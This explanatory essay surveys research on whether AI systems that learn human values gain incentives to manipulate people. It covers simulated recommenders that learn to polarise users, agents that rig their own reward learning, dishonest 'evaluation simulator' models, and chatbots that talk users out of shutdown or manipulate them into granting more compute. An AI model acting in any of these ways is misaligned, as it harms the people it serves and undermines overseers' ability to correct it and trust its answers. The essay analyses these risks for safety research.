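Under initial reward, the AI can still have a reason to change someone, even though the person's later values don't affect the score. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. By his original values, his score rises from −1 to 0. But the anxious Charlie misses his new target and worries about it, so he gives the same situation −5.

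ParetoUD is the authors' own attempt to permit good influence without having to decide which version of the person is right. ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability.) A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Here EU_θ is the expected total score as judged by the person in condition θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that satisfy this constraint, the AI chooses one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other can raise one version's score without lowering another's. In effect, every version of the person has a veto. Bob in his ordinary state vetoes the conspiracy theories, which seems right, but Diana when tired vetoes her trainer, which seems wrong.

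Requiring every version of a person to agree can still allow a questionable policy. In Charlie's case, the paper lists frightening him into aiming for three units as the best policy under ParetoUD, and marks it as hard to assess. Every version of Charlie is less disappointed when he drinks two units than when he drinks one, so none objects. But his score as he lives through it falls from −1 to −5. Each version takes its own level of anxiety for granted, and none scores the change from calm to anxious.

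Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A reward function in a DR-MDP scores what the AI does, so it can only indirectly express a preference about being influenced. They suggest that future versions could let people score changes from one reward function to another. A calm Charlie could then approve of drinking more water but disapprove of being frightened into it. A value model would need this information to check for manipulation.

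### Why Bob and Diana need different answers

Diana's example has the same numbers as Bob's. The tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, while the energised Diana scores them at 100 and −100. The actions also change her condition in the same way as in Bob's case. Yet most people would presumably say that the AI shouldn't convert Bob, and at least some would say that the trainer should nudge Diana. If these judgements are correct, any objective that uses only the mathematical structure of the DR-MDP will get at least one case wrong, because it has to treat the two alike. This argument applies to all such objectives, not only the eight in the table.

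One could add information that distinguishes the cases, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true, but Carroll and colleagues think it would be very hard in practice to elicit everything that matters, especially as rewards. They also point out that their examples already assume the AI knows each version's reward function exactly. Measuring what Bob wants more accurately would therefore not resolve the disagreement between the two Bobs.

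The comparison of the eight objectives is weaker evidence, because it covers only a small sample of the possible objectives, the examples are tiny, and the authors chose the numbers. They also say that their verdicts on which policies are acceptable are moral judgements that readers may reject. They conclude only that a straightforward solution may not exist, and that designers will have to trade off excessive caution against the risk of permitting bad influence. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people can generally help one another acceptably without a theory of what to do when someone's preferences change.

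The trade-off may also be easier for a check on individual messages than for an objective that determines everything an AI does. A personal trainer that does nothing is useless, but an AI whose draft fails a check can usually write another. Designers could require that the person, knowing how the influence works, would approve of it beforehand, and have the AI stop and ask if the value model predicts that they would regret it later. This would protect Bob and let Diana decide, when she isn't tired, that her trainer may push her when she is.

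Alice made a decision of this kind when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests. Following her instruction respects what she approved of beforehand, but if she can never withdraw it, a decision she made on one day will bind her indefinitely. She could have included an exception, for example by telling the assistant to give in if she still wanted fast food a week later. Alice could leave instructions because she knew which temptation to expect, but the man who becomes a conspiracy theorist probably never thought to leave any.

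## Does learning a person's values give an AI a reason to change them?

Suppose developers reward an AI for satisfying a man's values, as measured by a model that keeps learning them from his behaviour. The AI can raise its score by satisfying his current values, but also by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy. It could turn him into a conspiracy theorist for this reason, even though nobody designed it to have any goal about his beliefs.

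### Fanatics and yes-men

In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong describes how an instruction to "satisfy human preferences" typically goes wrong. The designers list many utility functions and tell the AI to maximise each one if the person agrees to it. The AI then does best by finding the function it can most easily score highly on and getting the person to agree to it, through propaganda, drugs or even brain surgery. Armstrong calls the result an engineered fanatic. For example, an artificial valet might find it hard to divide a man's fortune fairly among several grandnephews but easy to give everything to one of them, so it would do best by getting the man to want that.

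Armstrong looked for a way to detect whether an AI is changing a person's values rather than just learning them. Making someone a fanatic for one particular cause takes a lot of work, and the choice of cause depends on details of the AI's instructions. If the designers doubled the points for one utility function, the AI might try to make the person a fanatic for a different cause. If the AI were only learning the person's values, those values would end up the same however the points were scaled. Designers could therefore vary the scale and see whether the AI's plans for the person change.

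The test fails if the AI can turn the person into a yes-man who agrees to whatever it suggests. A yes-man is useful on almost any scale, so the AI would aim for the same yes-man before and after the change. He is also the worst case for a check based on endorsement, because he approves of every influence. The check would pass every draft, even with an accurate and up-to-date model of his values.

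An AI would score well if it turned people into fanatics or yes-men, but a real system may never find a way to do this. Carroll and colleagues list reasons why a system might not act on an incentive, including too little data, too little training, or settling on a strategy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

### How to draw an incentive

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to find incentives before they train a system. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a system as nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. Decision nodes represent the AI's choices, utility nodes represent what its training rewards, and structure nodes represent everything else that matters. An arrow means that the first node can affect the second. An arrow into a decision node means that the AI has the first node's value when it chooses.

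One of their examples has three nodes: the posts that a system shows, the user's opinion, and her clicks. The posts affect her clicks directly, because she likes some posts more than others. They also affect her opinion, which affects her clicks:

posts → opinion → clicks.

An AI has an instrumental control incentive on her opinion if a different opinion, with everything else unchanged, would change its expected score. More exactly, there must be some alternative decision *d* for which

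E[U, with O as it would be after *d*] ≠ E[U]

under every optimal policy. Here U is the AI's utility and O is the user's opinion.

Suppose the system can show a political post or a neutral one. The political post polarises the user, and she then clicks on it with probability 0.7. She clicks on the neutral post with probability 0.5, so the best policy is to show the political one. If she saw the political post while holding the opinion she would have had after the neutral one, she would click with probability 0.4. The system's expected reward would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, so it has an instrumental control incentive on her opinion.

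Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone shows whether such an incentive is possible. If no path runs from the AI's decision through her opinion to its utility, the incentive can't exist, whatever the numbers are. If there is such a path, some numbers would produce the incentive, but the actual numbers might not. In the example, the incentive would disappear if polarised and unpolarised users clicked equally often.

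Having the incentive is also different from intending to act on it. Ward and colleagues explain that intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from controlling the variable.

### Why a longer horizon matters

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply these diagrams to a program that recommends media. At step *x* the program receives a state Sₓ, which is mostly a record of the user's recent clicks, and makes a recommendation Aₓ. Both affect the next state, Sₓ₊₁. The program computes its reward, Rₓ, by comparing the two states to determine whether the recommendation succeeded.

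That diagram leaves out the user. Imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because his friends were in the cover photographs. Their records are identical, but she is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable θₓ for the user's interests. Interests affect the next record, and recommendations affect later interests. The program's decision can now reach its reward in two ways:

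- Aₓ → Sₓ₊₁ → Rₓ, where the user likes the recommendation
- Aₓ → θₓ₊₁ → Sₓ₊₂ → Rₓ₊₁, where the recommendation changes the user, which affects how she responds to the next one.

A program can affect its next reward by changing her interests, but it can't affect its current reward, Rₓ, that way. If it maximises only Rₓ, it has no instrumental control incentive on her interests, though it may still change them by accident. If it maximises the sum of its rewards, it can have that incentive.

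Whether it's worth using the path depends on how many steps remain. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on left-wing articles 40% of the time and right-wing ones 10% of the time, and seeing one right-wing article annoys her enough to raise the first figure to 45%. Over *n* recommendations, showing only left-wing articles earns 0.4*n* clicks on average. Starting with one right-wing article earns

0.1 + 0.45(*n* − 1).

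The second total is larger only if *n* is more than 7, so the program does better by annoying her first only when there are at least eight recommendations. With seven, the totals are equal. With two to six, the program would still benefit if she became more polarised, so it has the incentive, but polarising her loses more than it gains.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find a strategy like this. Their program made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. In the simulation, recommending the opposing side's articles raises the probability that users will click on their own side's, up to a maximum of 75%. The program used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much total reward each action will lead to. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding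 out what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and afterwards it benefited from the polarisation this had caused. It exploited four of the five simulated users in this way, all except the centrist.

The paper defines the incentive to tamper with users separately from acting on that incentive. User tampering is "learnable" if the program could get more reward by influencing the user's interests. A program "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect anyone's interests. Researchers can simulate that world, but a company studying real users can't observe it.

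Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarisation into the simulation, so the experiment is not evidence about how real people respond. They also chose a simple version of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, and larger systems may not. Still, the result shows that a program can learn to exploit users without anyone telling it to and without explicitly representing their interests.

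If developers replace clicks with the approval of a value model that learns from behaviour, the AI can still raise its score by changing the person. Its messages can affect what the person does, which changes the model and therefore the AI's score. A better value model wouldn't prevent this, because the AI gains only if the model detects that the person has changed.

### Choosing whom to ask

An AI can also bias what it learns without changing the person, by choosing where its evidence comes from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. The paper defines a learning process as one that takes the complete history of the agent's actions and observations and assigns a probability to each reward function the agent might be meant to maximise.

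The process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it will learn on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal the answer but not determine it. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

P(R | *h*) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | *h*),

where R is a reward function, *h* is the complete history, and the sum is over the possible environments μ. Any process that doesn't satisfy this is influenceable.

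The paper's example is a child choosing between banking and medicine, who can ask either their mother or their father and will accept the answer. Banking is easier to do well in, so it is worth 10 by the banker's reward function, while medicine is worth 1 by the doctor's. This procedure falls into different classes depending on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Type of process |
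| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They agree, with banker and doctor equally likely | 50% banker | 50% banker | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 50% banker | 50% banker | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker, the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the first row, the child discovers an answer that was already settled. In the second, neither parent is more likely to say "banker", so the child can't make that answer more likely on average by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents disagree, the answer still depends on that choice. In the third, the child knows both answers, and so chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

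Being unriggable is therefore not enough. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap its goals so that it will want the other side to win. The chance of wanting white to win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's earlier post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* has a similar case, in which an agent can either wait for a human to confirm its goal or pick one at random. If its learning process accepts both as evidence, the agent may pick at random because that is quicker.

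A riggable agent may even accept a loss on every goal it might have. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions, the child in the third row still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can be made to fail in this way just by relabelling its reward functions.

The same agent may also avoid asking. In a small grid world, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asks, its learning process treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. It goes for the banker's money without asking and credits itself with 4.9 points, although the correct reward function gives it −0.1.

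The woman's budgeting assistant could do either of these things. If she would say "save" on the morning after payday and "spend" on a lonely evening, and a preference for spending is easier to satisfy, the assistant has a reason to ask her in the evening. If it expects her to object to the holiday photographs, it may do better by never raising the subject. Neither strategy changes her values, so a test that only compares her values before and after would miss both.

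### What it costs to remove the incentive

Developers could freeze the value model before the AI starts to influence anyone. For a recommender, this means learning a user's preferences first and then rewarding the program for the clicks that the fixed model predicts, instead of the clicks it gets. The program then gets no extra reward for changing the user. But the model goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on their own. The program would keep recommending very little political content, because its model of them predates the change. To fix this, designers would have to update the model to match how the person would naturally change, without letting it learn from behaviour that the program might have caused. The paper describes this as an unsolved problem.

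Freezing the model may also leave the AI with an incentive to change the person's behaviour. For example, an AI scored by Charlie's original values might frighten him into drinking more water.

Another remedy is to **learn from counterfactual behaviour**, meaning what the person would have done had the AI acted differently. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent instructed to maximise whatever reward function is written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that function itself. If the instruction instead refers to the function someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, tampering with the envelope doesn't help the agent.

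To apply this more generally, the designers pick a default policy and define the correct reward function as the one the learning process would have learned under that policy. In the grid world, the default was to ask the mother. When each parent was equally likely to name either career, an ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected to score 5.2 points but scored only 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer, since the parents disagreed half the time. The counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother and scored 5.0.

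The designers had to decide that the mother's answer was correct, and someone applying the method to a value model would likewise have to choose a default. There must also be an answer for the AI to discover. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* thought that many everyday preferences exist from the start, but that preferences about the distant future probably don't exist in enough detail to act on.

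The method also makes later correction difficult. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, which conflicts with corrigibility. A person who can correct the model of their values at any time is better protected against its mistakes, but the AI then has a reason to influence those corrections.

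The remaining option is to let the person change but have the AI ignore the effects its actions have by changing them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) label part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, as "delicate state". They score each action as if the delicate state stayed as it would be under a default action, while the action had its ordinary effects on everything else.

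If the neutral post is the default in the example with the two posts, the political post now scores 0.4, because the calculation uses the opinion of someone who saw the neutral post. The neutral post scores 0.5, so the system shows it and no longer has an incentive to polarise her.

But suppose that unpolarised users clicked on the political post with probability 0.55. The system would then show them the post because they like it, and would still polarise them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trained this way may still systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect. They therefore require the state to be *stable*, meaning that it is unlikely to be harmed unless someone is trying to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but not if you fumble with it or use it as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be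 fairly stable, since most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. This seems less plausible for someone who gets most of their news from one system. Farquhar and colleagues say that proving stability is an open problem.

Path-specific scores are also difficult to calculate. Experiments can't identify them beyond a single step, so designers need a trustworthy causal model of how the person changes. Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of approach as hiding an incentive, since the system optimises as though its outputs had no effect on part of the user. They distinguish it from removing the incentive, for example by restricting what the system can do to people.

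### Keeping the person able to switch it off

People could instead accept that the incentive exists and make sure they can always stop the AI. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what this would require, using the example of a chatbot that earns reward for the time a user spends talking to it. The chatbot might talk her out of ending the conversation, or open a new window after she has ended it. They define a policy as *shutdown instructable* if it meets these conditions:

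- **Obedience.** If the user asks the AI to shut down, it does.
- **Vigilance.** The AI ensures that she asks whenever, given what she knows, she would be better off if it stopped.
- **Caution.** Shutting down never leaves her with an expected utility below zero, where zero is a neutral level.

The third condition prevents the AI from making itself indispensable.

They prove that such a policy always benefits the user, meaning that her expected utility is at least zero. Whenever stopping would be better for her, she asks the AI to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. She therefore does at least as well as if the AI had always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down would give her an expected utility of at least zero.

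A second theorem concerns autonomy. Suppose a person's values change, and her behaviour changes with them, but she remains vigilant. Carey and Everitt call an AI's policy non-obstructive if she would still be at least as well off as she would be with the AI shut down. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive under all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The conditions are strict because any lapse leaves some possible change of values under which she can't stop the AI from harming her.

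An AI with a good model of a person's values can produce the right outcome while taking the decision away from her. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into making the wrong request about whether it should shut down, then does the opposite of what she asks. The two reversals cancel out, so it shuts down exactly when she would want it to. But if she came to care about being obeyed for its own sake, this chatbot would leave her worse off than no chatbot at all.

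Shutdown instructability permits some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an AI cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person needn't shut it down, since they are better off overall. Checking each influence separately could still flag the manipulation, because the benefit of the cure wouldn't offset it.

The definition also needs something like a value model. Vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that satisfies all the conditions whenever any policy can, but the algorithm must be able to tell whether the person is vigilant. They concede that developers who knew the utility function could build an AI to maximise it. They hope that approximate methods, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the user, will come close enough, though their theorem requires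 vigilance with probability one. Making the AI indifferent to whether the person asks it to stop isn't sufficient, because an indifferent AI has no reason to tell her what she would need to know.

### Can training make the AI's answers honest?

A check on influence may also rely on the AI's answers to questions such as how a message will affect its reader. Developers can reward honest answers only if they can recognise them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training.

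In the proof, an answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the AI considers most probable given what it has observed. The proof compares an honest AI with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. Suppose an engineer trains a model to judge whether code is correct, and labels every training example accurately. An honest model and a model that predicts the engineer's labels will both get perfect scores. They will give different answers only later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

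Friedl and colleagues have one theorem for evaluators who make mistakes during training and another for evaluators who don't.

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable AI becomes an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training *may* produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

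In the first case, training rewards the AI for repeating the evaluator's mistakes, so it has an incentive to be dishonest. In the second, honest and dishonest AIs earn the same score, so training favors neither and could produce a dishonest one.

The theorems apply only to a "sufficiently capable" AI, meaning one whose policy stays optimal however its circumstances change, which no real system achieves. They also assume that the developers and the AI share the same set of variables, and that each question is about the value of one of them. The first theorem assumes that the AI's answer affects nothing except its own score, which isn't true of a chatbot whose answers change the person reading them. The second assumes that the training method doesn't tend to favour one capable AI over another.

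The result doesn't show that dishonesty is likely or that a value-based check can't work. A training method that happens to favour honest systems would avoid the problem described by the second theorem, and so would feedback based on the AI's internal workings instead of its answers. The paper suggests developing such feedback. The problem also doesn't arise where the evaluator would never be wrong.

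But people are often wrong about how something has influenced them. Suppose the woman with the budgeting assistant fully understands how hundreds of messages affect her and rates them all correctly. A value model that has learned what she would endorse will make the same predictions about these messages as one that has learned what she would rate highly. Their predictions may first differ on an influence she doesn't notice, such as holiday photographs that arrive only when she is lonely.

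## Do people have values definite enough for a model to capture?

A model of what the woman with the budgeting assistant would endorse is better than a model of what she would rate highly, but only if she has definite values that a model can learn. One reason to doubt this is that people's behaviour may not reveal what they want, however much of it an AI observes. Another is that they may not want anything definite yet, especially on the questions they ask an AI to help with.

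### One purchase, three explanations

Suppose an AI sales assistant is telling a man about a $200 online course. It shows him an accurate ten-minute countdown to a price rise to $300. He buys the course.

Perhaps he reasons well and wants the course, which is worth $250 to him. He would have bought it next week without the countdown, from which he usefully learned that waiting would cost him more. Or perhaps he would rather save his money. The course is worth only $150 to him, but scarcity distorts his judgement, and a running clock makes him act as though buying were worth another $80. That brings the total to $230, which is more than the $200 price, so he buys the course and ends up $50 worse off.

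Both explanations predict the purchase, but only the second makes the countdown manipulative. More observation might help decide between them. If the assistant left the price at $200 and showed no countdown, a man who wanted the course would eventually buy it, and a man who wanted to save wouldn't. But even if he didn't buy it, his purchase under the countdown could still be well reasoned, because the course might be worth $150 to him and catching an offer before it ends might give him another $80 worth of satisfaction.

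| Explanation | Buys at $200 with the countdown? | Buys at $200 without it? | Value to him of buying with the countdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound reasoner who wants the course | Yes | Yes, later | +$50 |
| Biased reasoner who wants to save | Yes | No | −$50 |
| Sound reasoner who enjoys catching an offer | Yes | No | +$30 |

The biased saver and the bargain lover will both buy the course for less than $230 when there is a countdown and for less than $150 when there isn't. They make the same choice at every price, so no amount of sales data can distinguish them.

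### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. They describe a person by the equation

π = p(R).

- π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation.
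- R is their reward function, which represents what they want.
- p is their "planner", which turns wants into actions. It includes all their biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs.

An AI can observe only a person's policy, π, which is what the person would do in each situation. For any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any set of wants. This holds even if the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data can't solve the problem.

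This ignorance could lead to serious mistakes. Whatever the AI then does on the person's behalf, some compatible set of wants would make its mistake at least half as bad as the worst one possible.

One might reply that the AI should prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that several absurd explanations do very well:

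- The man wants nothing at all and just follows his policy.
- He wants to do exactly what he does, and always takes the action that gives him the most of this immediately.
- He wants to avoid doing what he does, and always takes the action that he likes least.

A programmer could build any of these from the man's policy with a few extra lines of code, so none of them is much more complex than the simplest possible explanation. Every sensible explanation also has an absurd counterpart. If (p, R) fits the man's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. For example, if the sensible explanation is that he wants to save money and is fairly good at it, the absurd one is that he wants to waste money and is bad at it. The two minus signs cancel, so both explanations predict the same behaviour, and their programs are almost equally long.

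Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation will be more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it must explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this as a conjecture and support it with qualitative evidence, including the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple theory of what people want.

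### Is simplicity really insufficient?

One critic replied that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and one can invent absurd combinations there too, such as an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that will ever happen. The critic also found a gap in the conjecture. A sensible explanation of human behaviour is complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that generates the behaviour might use the sensible explanation to do so. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because each has to generate the behaviour and then add something to it.

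Armstrong answered that dividing a person into wants and planning is a way of interpreting them, not a natural fact. Dividing a person sensibly also requires deciding which habits are biases, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information. The three absurd explanations are easy to exclude by name, but others nearly as absurd will take their place. Simplicity still doesn't distinguish a sensible explanation from its twin. The critic thought this last point, if right, would count against Occam's razor in every field.

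The dispute matters less for manipulation than it may seem, because the critic also suspected that simplicity would be insufficient. The simplest account of a brain probably won't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. It will have many components, and people will have to argue about which ones an AI should respect and which it should try to improve on. In the countdown example, they would have to decide whether the man's response to a ticking clock reflects his values or an error in his reasoning.

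### Assumptions that could decide

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as reasoning fairly well. An AI needs such assumptions too, and how it judges the countdown depends on which ones its designers choose.

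A common assumption is that people are rational apart from random slips. In the standard version, the odds that someone takes one action instead of another are *e* raised to the difference in value between them. If the man buys nine times out of ten when he sees a countdown, the odds are 9 to 1, so the model assigns buying a value ln 9, or about 2.2 units, higher than not buying. This treats a consistent bias as a strong desire. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that AI systems may already be showing people manipulative advertisements and then naively concluding that those people really like the products. A value model built on this assumption would count the countdown as serving the man's values because it gets him to buy.

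Designers could instead assume a particular bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Evans and colleagues, who look for specific failings, such as short-sighted planning, while inferring a person's preferences. If the designers assumed that the effect of a clock is always a bias, they could infer from the man's choices at different prices that the course is worth $150 to him and that the bias adds $80. But the $80 would count as a bias only because the designers assumed it, and they would be wrong about anyone who enjoys catching an offer. The essay *You are not too irrational to know your preferences* argues against this habit of treating someone's wants as invalid because a "more rational" person has said so.

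The man's own testimony is probably the best evidence. Suppose he says on a quiet afternoon that he hates countdowns because they make him buy things he doesn't need. Most people would take that as settling the matter. Doing so requires another assumption, though a reasonable one, that his remark should count for more than his purchase, since both are behaviour. Testimony also isn't perfectly reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

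Looking inside the person's head might also help. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, and she stays in even though Bob has been betting confidently. She may want to win his money and think, from the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way. Someone who could read the program she was running could tell which explanation was right, because the program would contain either an estimate based on the cards and an instruction to stay in if she is likely to win, or an estimate based on Bob's behaviour and an instruction to stay in if she is likely to lose.

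But this works only if researchers know what the parts of the program represent. They would have to establish, for example, which brain activity stands for "my chance of winning". Similarly, a scan might show that the countdown caused the man stress and gave him no pleasure, but this would favour the bias explanation only if we also assume he doesn't want the stress.

### Predicting approval without finding the reward function

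The theorem applies only to dividing people's behaviour into wants and mistakes, not to predicting what they will do or say. A check based on whether someone would endorse an influence beforehand may not need that division. The AI can predict how the man would answer if someone explained how countdowns work and asked whether he approved of being shown one. The designers still make the normative assumption that his considered answer outranks his purchase, but they make it openly and only once. This is also a reason to train the value model mainly on what people say about ways of influencing them, and less on what they do under that influence.

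Armstrong and Mindermann's own definition of illegitimate influence does depend on the reward function. An AI "overrides" a person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their policy leads to high regret, meaning they do much worse by their own values than they could have. The countdown causes the saver a regret of $50, since he would have lost nothing without it. It causes the bargain lover no regret, and *withholding* it would cost him the $30 he would have gained.

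This definition has no neutral starting point. If a person reasons imperfectly, an AI that fails to make them perfectly rational also counts as overriding their reward function. The paper concludes that an AI that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them, and notes that the definition doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination. Asking what the person endorses avoids some of these problems, because the saver can object to countdowns without wanting an AI to take over his shopping.

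### Asking to be taught what to value

The man may know exactly what he wants, even if his purchases don't show it. But the billionaire asks his valet to teach him what makes a charity good because he doesn't know. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong says that the valet has almost unlimited power over both the donation and the billionaire's future values.

Suppose the valet has prepared three honest lessons. One is about the cost of saving a life and would lead the billionaire to a malaria charity. Another is about how farm animals live and would lead him to an animal charity. The third is about what his home town did for him and would lead him to its hospital. A value model correctly predicts that he would approve of any of the lessons beforehand and be glad of it afterwards.

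The designers could have the model give each charity a probability of one third, but this would differ from ordinary uncertainty. If the valet doesn't know whether his employer would like tea or coffee, he can ask. To find out which charity his employer would prefer, he has to explain something about the charities, and the explanation helps produce the answer. Armstrong thought Christiano's test of questioning the AI about its aims wouldn't help much here either.

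A value model might still detect such a case. The AI could take several lessons the person would approve of and predict where each one leads. If they all lead to the hospital, the choice of lesson hardly matters. If they lead to different charities, whoever picks the lesson is largely picking the charity, and the AI should tell the billionaire so before it begins. He could then choose a lesson himself or ask for all of them. The order and wording of the list would also influence him, but probably much less than a single lesson would if he didn't know there were others.

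The billionaire's case is unusual only in degree. A commenter on *You are not too irrational to know your preferences* points out that someone who dislikes an ice cream may come to like it after trying it a few times, or if it becomes high-status among their friends. On this view, every action changes a person's preferences to some extent, so an AI can't wait for those preferences to settle.

### Drawing attention to one part of a divided mind

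People's values can also conflict. The respondent who suggested the value model in 2019 thought false understanding was the easier kind of manipulation to deal with, since one could test whether a person had become better at making predictions. The respondent thought it was harder to stop an AI from interfering with the competing parts of a person's mind. An AI might explain to one part how some of the others work, or draw attention to some parts and not others.

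Suppose the billionaire wants to help strangers, repay his home town and be admired. The valet truthfully remarks that the billionaire has given to the hospital only in years when it named something after him. The billionaire starts to distrust his affection for the hospital and gives the money to the malaria charity. He has acquired no new motives and understands himself better. But the valet could just as truthfully have said that his employer became interested in malaria after a dinner with people he wanted to impress.

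The problem of separating wants from mistakes also arises here. The billionaire's desire for admiration might be one of his values, or it might be a bias that interferes with his wish to help. The critic of Armstrong and Mindermann discussed a similar case, in which someone says he cares about the poor but donates little, and does so conspicuously and to ineffective causes. He may care but have several failings that get in the way, or he may want other people, and himself, to believe that he cares. The second explanation is simpler, but if the AI offers him that explanation, he may start trying to become someone who does care.

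A value model can't determine which of these motives reflects who the billionaire really is. But it might correctly predict that he would object if he knew the valet was pointing out only the vain motives behind his gifts to the hospital. He can have a clear opinion about this way of influencing him even if he has no settled opinion about hospitals and malaria.

### Prediction and free will

Steven Byrnes doubts that the distinction between good and bad influence is stable enough to build on. His 2026 essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues roughly as follows:

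1. When we watch someone reach for a cup of coffee, we can't predict their exact movements, but we can predict that they will end up drinking it. We say that they want the coffee, and we intuitively treat this want as a starting point with no cause of its own.
2. We think of ourselves in the same way. Each of us seems to contain a self whose free will is the ultimate source of our actions.
3. On this picture, a person is manipulated when their action has its source in someone else's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it, it seems that Bob was really the one who acted and that Ahmed was his instrument.
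4. But wants do have causes. An empty stomach releases a hormone called ghrelin, and the person starts wanting food. The more reliably we can predict a want from its causes, the less it seems to come from the person's free will.
5. A very capable AI will predict people very well. It will see even their deepest desires as products of biology and circumstance that respond predictably to what it does. A programmer has no notion of letting a user interface decide for itself, and the AI may come to see people in a similar way.
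6. The idea of manipulation may therefore fail to restrain such an AI, and may have no precise definition that is useful for alignment.

Byrnes calls the conclusion his current guess. If the argument is right, relying on a value model is awkward for the proposal, because the better the model predicts a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice is really theirs.

However, a predictable decision can still have different kinds of causes. The pension figures influenced the woman with the budgeting assistant by telling her about her pension, while the holiday photographs influenced her by reaching her when she was lonely. An AI that could predict her perfectly would still be able to distinguish these causes, and more clearly than we can. Steps 4 and 5 show that one intuition about manipulation gets weaker as prediction improves, but a definition could rest on the difference between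 these causes instead.

Byrnes has a further reason to think that a capable AI wouldn't be restrained by the concept of manipulation. A NASA engineer walking home at night has the impression that the moon is following along, but doesn't use that impression to plan a lunar mission. An AI might likewise keep a rough, human-like idea of manipulation while planning with a detailed model of people that doesn't include it. Human behavior isn't very reassuring on this point, since people who become good at changing what others want usually take full advantage of it and call it inspiration or charismatic leadership.

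He also looked for a better definition and didn't find one. Besides rejecting the proposal that the AI have no stake in what people end up wanting, and having doubts about idealised reflection, he considers these ideas:

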